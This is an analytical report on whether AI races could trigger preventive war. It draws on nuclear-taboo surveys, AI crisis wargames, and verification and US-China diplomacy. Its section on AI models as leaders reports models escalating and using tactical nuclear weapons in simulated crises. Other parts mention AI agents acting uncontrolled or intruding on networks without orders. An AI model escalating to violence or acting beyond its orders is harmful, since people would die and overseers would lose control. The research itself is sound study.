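*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) describes a July 2015 survey that presented a modern version of Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacked an American warship after the United States imposed economic sanctions, and Congress declared war. Respondents chose between a ground invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers and an air strike on an Iranian city. Different groups read different versions.

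| Alternative to the invasion | Share who preferred the strike |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Conventional strike killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | Almost half |

Sagan and Valentino give the first two figures in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange with critics. The 11-percentage-point gap between the two figures indicates some aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, since the number of deaths was the same. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* reports that in the third version, 59 percent would have approved of the strike once the president had ordered it, including some who would not have chosen it themselves.

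Respondents also had motives other than saving soldiers. According to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, more than 40 percent still preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians when the alternative was a diplomatic settlement that let Ayatollah Khamenei remain as a spiritual leader. Belief in retribution was strongly related to support for using nuclear weapons, and most supporters thought the Iranian people were partly to blame for not overthrowing their government. Women were as willing as men to support a nuclear strike, and in some versions more willing.

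There is little sign that the public would object more strongly to an ally's use of nuclear weapons than to its own government's. Schwartz (2024) tested the prediction in NSC 68 that foreigners would react more negatively than Americans to an American nuclear war. In his surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, support for nuclear use was no lower when a friendly country carried it out, with between 37 and 54 percent in favor. None of the targets in his scenarios had nuclear weapons, which he cautions could matter.

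These experiments are convincing evidence that American public opinion would not reliably stop a president from using nuclear weapons during a war. They are weaker evidence about whether it would stop a president from starting one. Sagan and Valentino's respondents were given a scenario in which Iran had attacked and thousands of American lives were at stake, which is closer to the situation in 1945 than to the years that followed. A president who proposed killing 100,000 Chinese civilians because of what an AI laboratory might produce next year would probably find less support.

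Leaders may also be more reluctant than the public. Truman felt responsible for the decision in a way that a survey respondent does not, and he had to consider what the Soviet Union would do next. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an essay in the journal *International Organization*, calls this kind of survey research "theoretically problematic" as a guide to why states have not used nuclear weapons, although it accepts that the body of evidence is impressive.

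The reason for restraint also affects how long it will last. If leaders avoid nuclear weapons because the weapons kill too many civilians, a smaller and more accurate one could weaken their objections, but accuracy should matter less if they fear crossing a recognised line. The same reasoning applies to a cyber weapon expected to disable an army without killing anyone.

### How far the record can be trusted

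The cases are too few to distinguish between the explanations with much confidence. Only one country has ever had a nuclear monopoly, and that monopoly lasted four years. A different president, a larger stock of bombs or a Soviet attack on Berlin might have changed the outcome.

Leaders' real reasons are also hard to discover. Officials who favoured preventive war after 1945 had a reason to be discreet, and those who opposed it for practical reasons may have preferred to cite morality. Democracies have opened many of their archives, but many records of Soviet and Chinese leaders' discussions remain secret. Successful covert attacks may be missing from the record. Iran might still blame faulty machines for the damage Stuxnet caused if the worm had not spread beyond its target.

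The long period without nuclear war is reassuring, but it does not prove that the danger was small. If the chance of a nuclear attack had been 3.6 percent every year since 1945, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through those 81 years without one. A risk that high is therefore barely compatible with the record, and if it continued, there would be a 52 percent chance of an attack in the next 20 years. The true risk may be far lower, and it has surely varied.

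Survivorship bias makes the record look even better. Historians can describe how wisely leaders behaved in the Cuban missile crisis because it did not end in a general nuclear war. If it had, few historians would be left to count it as a failure. This bias affects judgements about catastrophic wars more than judgements about limited attacks such as Osirak, which leave plenty of witnesses.

### What AI changes

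Deniability weakens the fear of retaliation, which seems to have been the most reliable restraint. The Soviet Union would have known who had dropped an atomic bomb on Moscow, but the victim of a cyberattack or a biological attack disguised as a natural outbreak may not know who did it. Deniability protects attackers most when the operation is small. If a nuclear power lost most of its military networks during a crisis with a single enemy, it would have little doubt who was responsible and might retaliate without waiting for proof.

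Deniability can also help prevent escalation after an attack, as it may have done in Syria. If both governments can pretend that a damaged data centre was an accident, the victim's leaders face less pressure to respond. But a government that had learned this from Syria and Stuxnet might attack more often, expecting its victims to stay quiet, and one of them might eventually respond.

AI could raise leaders' confidence in an attack more than it raises the attack's real chance of success. In 1946, American planners could see that their nine bombs were too few. A state with an AI system that works would not face that limit, because it can run many copies. It can also rehearse cheaply. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on a defended network cost a few hundred dollars each. After a hundred successful rehearsals, leaders may be far too confident about attacking networks they have never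 seen. Hidden missiles and submarines would still be physically hard to destroy, so doubt should still discourage an attempt to disarm a nuclear power completely.

The nuclear taboo has an advantage over cyber norms because everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded. Thomas Schelling similarly argued that "no gas" is a simpler rule for enemies to keep than "some gas". Cyber operations offer no such simple rule, because spying looks much like preparing an attack. Cyberattacks also produce no pictures like those of Hiroshima. The norm against biological weapons is stronger than cyber norms and is backed by a treaty, but if an attack were disguised as a natural outbreak, others could not be sure that anyone had broken the rule.

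The effect of a short lead is less certain. The American atomic monopoly lasted long enough for officials to debate preventive war and for the public to hear some of that debate. It continued after the monopoly ended, and in 1950 the general who ran the Air War College lost his post after boasting that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic facilities in a week. A government with a six-month lead in AI might have to decide whether to use it before most of its officials knew the lead existed.

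A rival that will catch up in six months can soon retaliate, which gives the leader a reason to be careful. A short lead also leaves too little time for most military preparations. In 1946 the United States would have needed years to build enough bombs and train enough crews for a war with the Soviet Union. The danger is greatest if the weapon is ready to use as soon as the laboratory finishes it, as a cyber weapon might be, because leaders could then attack before they had time to consider whether they should.

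## What people decide in simulated AI crises

No government is known to have decided whether to go to war over a rival's AI-enabled weapon, so the only historical evidence is by analogy. Researchers have therefore run tabletop exercises, in which people play leaders and talk through an invented crisis. Some have given the leaders' roles to AI models instead.

### What an exercise can show

RAND runs a large series of crisis exercises called "Day After AGI". In a typical two-hour exercise, 10 to 16 people act as the US president's senior security advisers. They read intelligence reports about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options from their fictional staffs and recommend a response. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they decide again. When the first report on the series came out, Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 exercises using nine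 scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds on its web page.

Simulated crises are a good way to find out what information people would want before acting, and which of it they would lack. In one scenario, players wanted to disconnect the country's most vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know which parts were most vulnerable. The exercises also show how people reason from a piece of news to a recommendation, which formal models of races leave out.

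These games can't show how likely real leaders would be to attack. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Nobody dies if a player makes a mistake, and the players only advise an imaginary president. This could bias the results in either direction, since a player might recommend an attack lightly or avoid recommending one in front of colleagues.

The number of runs is also small. Even if players behaved exactly as real leaders would, the true chance of an attack could still be as high as 39 percent after six runs without one, because a chance that high would produce six peaceful runs about one time in 20. The equivalent figure is 26 percent after ten peaceful runs and 7 percent after 43.

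Many players in simulated crises are not leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants across four exercises. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff and the other 33 were analysts. In one group of 12, nine were junior analysts and only one had worked in government.

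### Four RAND scenarios

The reports on the series include these four scenarios:

| Scenario | Published | Runs | The crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | October 2025 | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have got there |
| Robot Insurgency | October 2025 | 4 | A huge cyberattack of unknown origin turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
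| Cyber Surprise | March 2026 | Reportedly 6 | China suddenly gains a powerful AI cyber capability |
| Viral Uplift | April 2026 | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons |

Cyber Surprise is closest to the invented example of States A and B, with the United States in B's position. According to second-hand summaries, players favoured acquiring the Chinese capability or disrupting it. If so, they looked for ways to end China's lead without a general war. Stealing a copy would leave China's system intact and might go unnoticed, but disrupting the system would be the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on, and China might retaliate.

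In Two Moonshots, players mostly looked for ways to speed up American AI. They often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they considered giving AI companies access to classified data, according to Predd and colleagues. A government that did this would be racing to build AI even as it refrained from attacking its rival.

Players who read the same reports still disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's. Those who worried more about safety would give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In terms of RAND's formal model, American officials might disagree among themselves about which game they are playing, regardless of what China thinks.

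The 119 participants in Viral Uplift gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. According to Shenk and colleagues, the participants also debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence lay. According to a third-party summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), participants thought advanced AI capabilities probably could not be contained and preferred to build resilience, for example by developing more medical countermeasures.

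The scenario may explain much of this emphasis on defence. The virus had escaped by accident and was already spreading, so bombing a laboratory would not have helped those infected. Several groups were also seeking similar weapons, so there was no single programme to destroy. Participants might give quite different advice if one hostile state were about to finish a biological weapon.

At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, NTI (2025) gathered senior figures from government, industry, universities and think tanks to respond to a fictional pandemic started by terrorists. NTI's *safeguarding against global catastrophe* reports, among other findings, that existing security regimes are not equipped for AI-enabled biological threats but that governments could intervene at several points. Because the attackers were terrorists, the exercise provides little evidence about how states would treat each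 other.

### Not knowing whom to blame

Uncertainty about who was responsible held players back more clearly than any principle did. In Robot Insurgency, the cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the intelligence agencies can't say who did it. Players in all four exercises discussed whether China was involved, and their recommendations depended on the answer:

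- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread.

The United States could hardly combine the first of these with either of the others. Groups learn in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, so a group that had mobilised against China would have confronted a country whose help it needed.

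Suppose, using invented values, that wrongly confronting China would bring a loss of 100 and failing to confront it when it was guilty would bring a loss of 50. The United States should then confront China only if it is at least 67 percent sure that China is guilty. If officials expect further attacks and raise the loss from inaction to 150, they need to be only 40 percent sure. Players seem to have reasoned this way. Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks made players favour more aggressive responses, even though it gave them no more evidence of who was responsible.

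Doubt about who was responsible also delayed retaliation in a set of exercises in which China or Russia was the likely culprit. One participant, quoted in an account carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), wanted to impose costs without escalating but was "not sure who to impose costs against". Another said they had to stall for time yet take forceful action. This restraint lasts only until leaders get the evidence or lose patience. It would also fail if the evidence pointed to the wrong country.

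Players in Robot Insurgency found some measures they could take without knowing who the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government that prepared these measures in advance would have an alternative to retaliation in the first days.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all instead of responding. They also hesitated to act against a company that their own government had funded. The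 scenario had no hostile state to attack, so the sessions are evidence of slowness rather than restraint, though slowness can also give officials time to discover that an alarm is false.

### Games with two sides

Everyone in a RAND exercise plays for the same government, and the second turn is scripted in advance. The players therefore never learn how a rival would have reacted to their choices, and the exercise cannot reproduce the situation in Schelling's account of surprise attack, where two frightened governments drive each other towards war.

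Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to advanced AI, typically played by four opposing teams that represent governments and technology companies (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, 2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the game's three lead facilitators learned from 43 sessions played between September 2020 and July 2024.

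In these games, American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. The games often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI", the kind of preventive attack the theory predicts. Some teams used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events.

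Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it. Deception was common even when teams had agreed to slow down. The longer the facilitators ran the game, the more they worried about a direct war over AI. They also came to think that good outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments, which would address the losing side's main reason to attack.

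These findings deserve some caution. They rest on the memories of three people, gathered through structured questioning by an independent party, and a game that ends in war is probably easier to remember than one that ends in agreement. One of the game's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules create race-like conditions. Players also don't have to live with the consequences of a war they start near the end of the game. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, the approaching end removes a reason to cooperate.

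The games are also somewhat dated. They all took place before AI models could take over even a small simulated company network, so players had to imagine the capabilities that might frighten a government. Players today might take the threat more seriously, which could make them quicker to negotiate or to attack.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, leaving no single winner. This result fits poorly with the idea of a decisive lead. If teams that were behind could have foreseen a tie, they would have had less reason for war. The military action therefore seems to have come from games in which one side was visibly ahead, or at least from players who thought one side was.

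### The exercise with American lawmakers

The Red Kraken exercise, which CSIS ran on 21 July 2026, put members of two House committees in charge of American cyber defences and had an AI agent play China. CSIS researchers trained the agent, also called Red Kraken, on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The participants included the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. In the scenario, China surrounds Taiwan with a huge military exercise in the summer of 2027, and American officials can't tell whether it is applying pressure, starting a blockade or preparing to invade.

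Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, including ports, railways and airports, and five involved AI, such as the software that plans shipments. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The lawmakers spread their tokens widely, while the agent concentrated its tokens on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then also attacked the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with their customers. In the last move, it attacked AI logistics software that the lawmakers had left undefended, trying to corrupt the data American commanders would use to make decisions.

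Much of this follows from the rules. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target. An attacker who sees this can put five on each of four targets and win all four. The defender could protect those four only by leaving others exposed, and the attacker could then switch to the exposed ones. Real attackers do look for neglected targets, so the lesson is useful, but any players would learn it from a game with these rules.

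The exercise could not test whether China would hold back, because the scenario included a Chinese attack from the start. The lawmakers had more freedom, and their restraint was tested when they had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Defense One reports that the organisers asked journalists to leave before play began so that participants could speak candidly, and CSIS's account focuses on how the participants allocated their defences.

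### How much the designers decide

In exercises where one government responds to a crisis, participants have mostly advised investigating, strengthening defences or speeding up research. Players have more often used force in games where opposing teams race to win. The exercises also differ in their rules, players and length, so comparing them can't show whether rivalry itself causes escalation.

Designers also influence results in less obvious ways. RAND's players discuss courses of action that the researchers have written, and it is easier to recommend an option on the list than to invent one. For Robot Insurgency, the research team deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. It also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes make the exercise better, but the four runs were therefore not exact repetitions of one experiment.

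The choice of participants also matters. RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others who had shown an interest in it. These people probably find a sudden leap in AI more believable than the average cabinet member does, so they might respond faster than a real president, who might dismiss the warning.

A better test would change one feature of a scenario and keep the rest the same. CSIS did this in its 2023 crisis game by giving only one of two groups an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities. With many more players, researchers could use the same method to vary how long a lead would last, or whether the rival could prove it was holding back.

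### AI models playing the leaders

Researchers can run hundreds of games with AI models for the price of gathering officials once. This solves the problem of small samples but leaves open what the games represent. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. They tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races. In rare cases, a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are now far out of date, and one of them had not gone through the usual safety training.

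Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had newer models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The scenarios included fear of a first strike and a shift in the balance of power. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none chose to give in, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

The same model could behave very differently from one scenario to another. In a match against Gemini built around the fear of a first strike, Claude correctly identified the spiral of mutual fear and de-escalated. When two copies of Claude faced each other during a shift in power, one of them ordered an expanded nuclear campaign on the fifth turn. A model's behavior in one kind of crisis therefore does not show whether it is generally cautious or aggressive.

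Restraint was a disadvantage in these games. GPT-5.2 held back in scenarios without a time limit, even when it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could escalate without being punished. In scenarios with a deadline, it was far more willing to escalate. Claude gained by credibly threatening to go one step further, which the strategist Herman Kahn called escalation dominance. Payne concludes that the results support Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, as long as escalation stays under control.

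That last condition matters most. If two governments both follow Kahn's advice and neither backs down, they get the worst outcome in a game of chicken. Whether escalation succeeds in a simulation also depends on how its designers score it. A model that wins territory after a limited nuclear exchange has lost no real cities, and it has no voters, family or memory of Hiroshima to restrain it. The study is therefore weak evidence of what a president would do, though it is good evidence of how these models handle a strategic contest.

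*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Humans and models agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Describing the human players to the models as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change the models' choices, so the models are poor substitutes for particular leaders.

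The same doubt applies to the agent in Red Kraken, which learned from operations that Chinese hackers carried out in peacetime. No records show what China's leaders would order during a war over Taiwan, so the agent may be a good guide to Chinese methods but a poor guide to whether Beijing would use them. CSIS, however, believes the exercise demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, and it wants Congress to test draft laws against such agents.

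### AI models as advisers

A government is more likely to ask an AI model for advice than to put one in charge. When a model only advises, an aggressive recommendation does harm only if a person accepts it, so how people treat the advice matters. In *AI GONE AWRY Game*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas describe a game they ran at the Hoover Institution from August 2023 to November 2024. Players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how best to use a new AI tool as a crisis over Taiwan grew worse.

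People may reject advice that sounds reckless but accept a false statement that sounds routine, as the officers did when they received the AI-written report on the Chinese ship. An adviser model could therefore cause an attack without recommending one, for example by giving a group like the Robot Insurgency players an overconfident assessment that China was responsible.

Armed forces may also give people less time to object. The US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies into a cyber exercise about a Pacific war, and afterwards considered giving AI agents more autonomy, especially in wartime. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army was working on a "risk continuum" policy for deciding when to loosen human control. These agents defend networks, and human operators may be too slow to stop an AI-run attack. But players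 in other exercises held back because they stopped to ask who was attacking them, and an agent allowed to act alone will pause to check this only if its designers make it do so.

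## How rivals could make restraint safe

A government that delays a weapon or leaves a rival's laboratory alone risks giving the rival time to get ahead or attack. Governments could reduce that risk by making attacks less rewarding, agreeing on limits they can check, or taking small steps that each side continues only while the other does the same. Many American officials would rather rely on staying ahead.

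### Making an attack less rewarding

Karl Mueller, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, writes that two things have to happen before an AI race leads to war. Leaders need a new motive for using force, such as fear or overconfidence, and they must then decide that an attack is worth its likely consequences. He concentrates on the decision to attack, and describes three ways to influence it:

- Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can harden its data centres, hide them or keep spare capacity elsewhere.
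- Threatened punishment makes an attack more costly.
- Reassurance makes peace more attractive, for example through openness about a project or an agreement to share technology.

Suppose a rival expects to lose L if an AI project continues. An attack would stop the project with probability q, but the victim would retaliate with probability r, and the rival would then lose R. The rival expects to gain from attacking if qL is greater than rR. The values below are invented.

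| Situation | q | L | r | R | qL against rR | Attack worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50 | 50% | 40 | 30 against 20 | Yes |
| Protection | 30% | 50 | 50% | 40 | 15 against 20 | No |
| Harsher threat | 60% | 50 | 50% | 80 | 30 against 40 | No |
| Harsher threat, but attack hard to trace | 60% | 50 | 20% | 80 | 30 against 16 | Yes |
| Reassurance | 60% | 30 | 50% | 40 | 18 against 20 | No |
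| Hidden project that alarms the rival | 30% | 80 | 50% | 40 | 24 against 20 | Yes |

Each method works alone in this example, but threats and secrecy can fail. Threats are weak against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Secrecy makes a project harder to hit, but a rival who can't see the project may assume the worst. Visible protection, such as spare power supplies and backup copies of a model, is less likely to cause this problem.

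Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection and does not aim to win or slow the race to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however AGI arrived. Frelinger and Mueller take their inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

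The strategy could make waiting less dangerous, although it does not aim to slow anyone down. In RAND's formal model of the race, B is what a country receives if its rival gets AGI first. With the values used earlier (A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 5), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If better defences raised B above 75 for both countries, it would become a stag hunt. Each country can improve its defences without the other's permission. But a change that large would be difficult, because the defences would have to work against weapons nobody has seen.

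Michael Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also depends on resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants better intelligence on rival programmes, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and stronger protection for infrastructure and society. He admits the promises would be too weak on their own because the two countries trust each other so little.

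Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace held because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. The criticism is strong, but his own proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. If one laboratory made a sudden leap, its rivals might not have time to adapt their defences. Mazarr also accepts that a single clear threshold could tempt leaders to act.

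### Why AI is hard to inspect

A promise not to build a weapon is worth more if others can check it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (also in Kreps and colleagues) argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where an agreement would need checks that states would not accept. They consider whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The table applies their argument to some familiar cases.

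| | Used in a narrow niche | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian versions look different | Missile submarines: satellites can count them | Military aircraft: outsiders can count them without entering factories |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Uranium enrichment: inspectors must go inside, but see few unrelated secrets | AI: inspectors must look closely, and would see a great deal else |

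To find out whether State A was using its system for breaking into networks only to repair A's own software, for example, State B would have to send inspectors. They would have to examine the model, its instructions and the flaws it had found, and B would then know how to attack A.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments make military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware for military systems or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards and help with the cost of complying, and members would keep access to lucrative markets.

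Watermarks and separate military hardware could work for products that companies sell openly, such as software for military drones, but they are less convincing for cyber weapons. A watermark identifies a system only if its owner wants it identified, and a government can run an unmarked copy of a civilian model on ordinary chips. Separate military hardware would help only if civilian hardware could not do the same job.

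Commercial penalties also deter companies better than they deter states. Suppose a company would earn 20 from a secret military product and lose 100 if the cartel expelled it. A chance of detection above 20 percent would deter it. A government that valued the weapon at 150 would accept the same penalty even if it were certain to be caught. The cartel would also need Chinese companies as members at a time when Washington is restricting their access to chips.

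### What monitoring could and could not observe

Training very large models is the easiest AI activity to monitor. Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI combines these images with permits and other public records to estimate how much power large sites can draw.

Suppose two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The table gives rough figures for a country that tried to cheat with Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

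| Number of chips | Power needed | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |

A foreign intelligence service would probably notice the largest site, but it might overlook the middle one among ordinary data centres. The smallest would be easy to hide but too slow to be useful. Newer chips are faster, and better methods let developers do more with fewer calculations, so the two countries would have to keep lowering the limit.

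*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what the chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. The monitoring devices could in principle confirm that a data centre was following a rule without revealing anything else, which would offer a partial way out of the dead zone.

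Several imperfect checks can be powerful together. If each of the six checks had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 88 percent. That chance would be much lower if the same trick defeated several of them. Baker and colleagues warn that developers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Governments that wait for a crisis before funding this work may therefore have no devices ready to install.

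Even a perfect system for monitoring training would miss much of the danger from cyber weapons, because using a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In the AI Security Institute's hardest test, a successful attack with GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. No inspector could find a job that small among the ordinary work in the world's data centres. Monitoring training could delay the next, more capable model, but it would do little to stop governments from using the models they already have.

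A treaty on data centres would miss even more of a biological programme. Many specialised models for biology need much less computing power than the largest language models, and scientists still have to do the decisive work in a laboratory. Fearon notes that Volpe has placed biotechnology in the dead zone too. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and such a treaty would not add any.

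### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far chosen small political commitments that need no inspectors. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was fairly easy to make because neither leader had an obvious reason to give that decision to a machine. It did not cover AI systems that might advise a president or warn of an attack, and a false warning could be disastrous even if a person gave the final order.

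When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, both governments described the agreement in similar terms, although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The first session had taken place in September during the two countries' trade talks, according to a statement from China's commerce ministry carried by the business news outlet Yicai.

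Both sides had plans for the next session. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who leads the US side, wanted to share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators who described a more detailed agenda, in which the two countries would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly. The commentary also argued that failing to report should have consequences.

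The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the session for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether the session took place or what it produced.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would cover far more than the promise about nuclear weapons. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

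China's account was more cautious. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from volny.centrum.cz, says the Chinese foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI safety risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

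The words "a human being involved" could mean a commander who examines each target, or one who approves a whole campaign and then lets AI systems run it. In a cyber operation that lasts minutes, the second is more likely. An unwritten promise this vague could still help officers who oppose handing more decisions to machines, because they can cite it within their own government, but it gives a rival little reason to be less vigilant.

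The two armed forces are also discussing ordinary accidents. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it. These talks deal mainly with encounters between ships and aircraft, but many of the same officials would handle a dispute over an AI system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

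### What an incident channel would need

The incident channel is meant to address a danger that has already appeared, an AI agent that breaks into foreign networks without orders. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to do it. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

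A denial would prove little unless it came with something an attacker would not want to give away. In the earlier example of a runaway AI agent from State A, State B saw a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was the start of an attack. The chance that A would tell B how to find and remove the agent would be 80 percent if A were innocent, but only 10 percent if A were attacking. Receiving this information should therefore lower B's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 5 percent.

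If A says nothing, B's estimate should rise to 66 percent. A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming, which could worsen a crisis if A's officials were slow or did not yet know about the agent. States have gone silent in ordinary crises, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

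Secrecy is another obstacle, and Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. But he thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

### Calls to slow down

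Alexandr Wang, a co-author of MAIM who is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that humanity could lose control to superintelligence. He wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path". VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

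A company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a state that does. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer slower progress but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, the remaining race would be between American companies, which could agree on a slower pace.

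A government can police its own companies more easily than it can inspect a rival's, so Amodei's plan has some appeal, but it needs a government willing to act. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulations. But in Shenzhen that same week, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Without outside checks, companies could also easily break an agreement among themselves, and Chinese leaders might see it as a truce among Americans to consolidate their lead.

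### Whether a lead is a better safeguard

The case for staying ahead is that it doesn't require trusting Beijing. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he says attackers use in cyberattacks. A country that is well ahead can also spend longer testing a system, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A country with a lead may also find diplomacy easier. In the AFP article carried by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of Brookings said that Trump's confidence in the American position gives him more freedom to approve talks on AI. The United States pursued talks in November 2026 while restricting China's access to chips and to computing power rented abroad.

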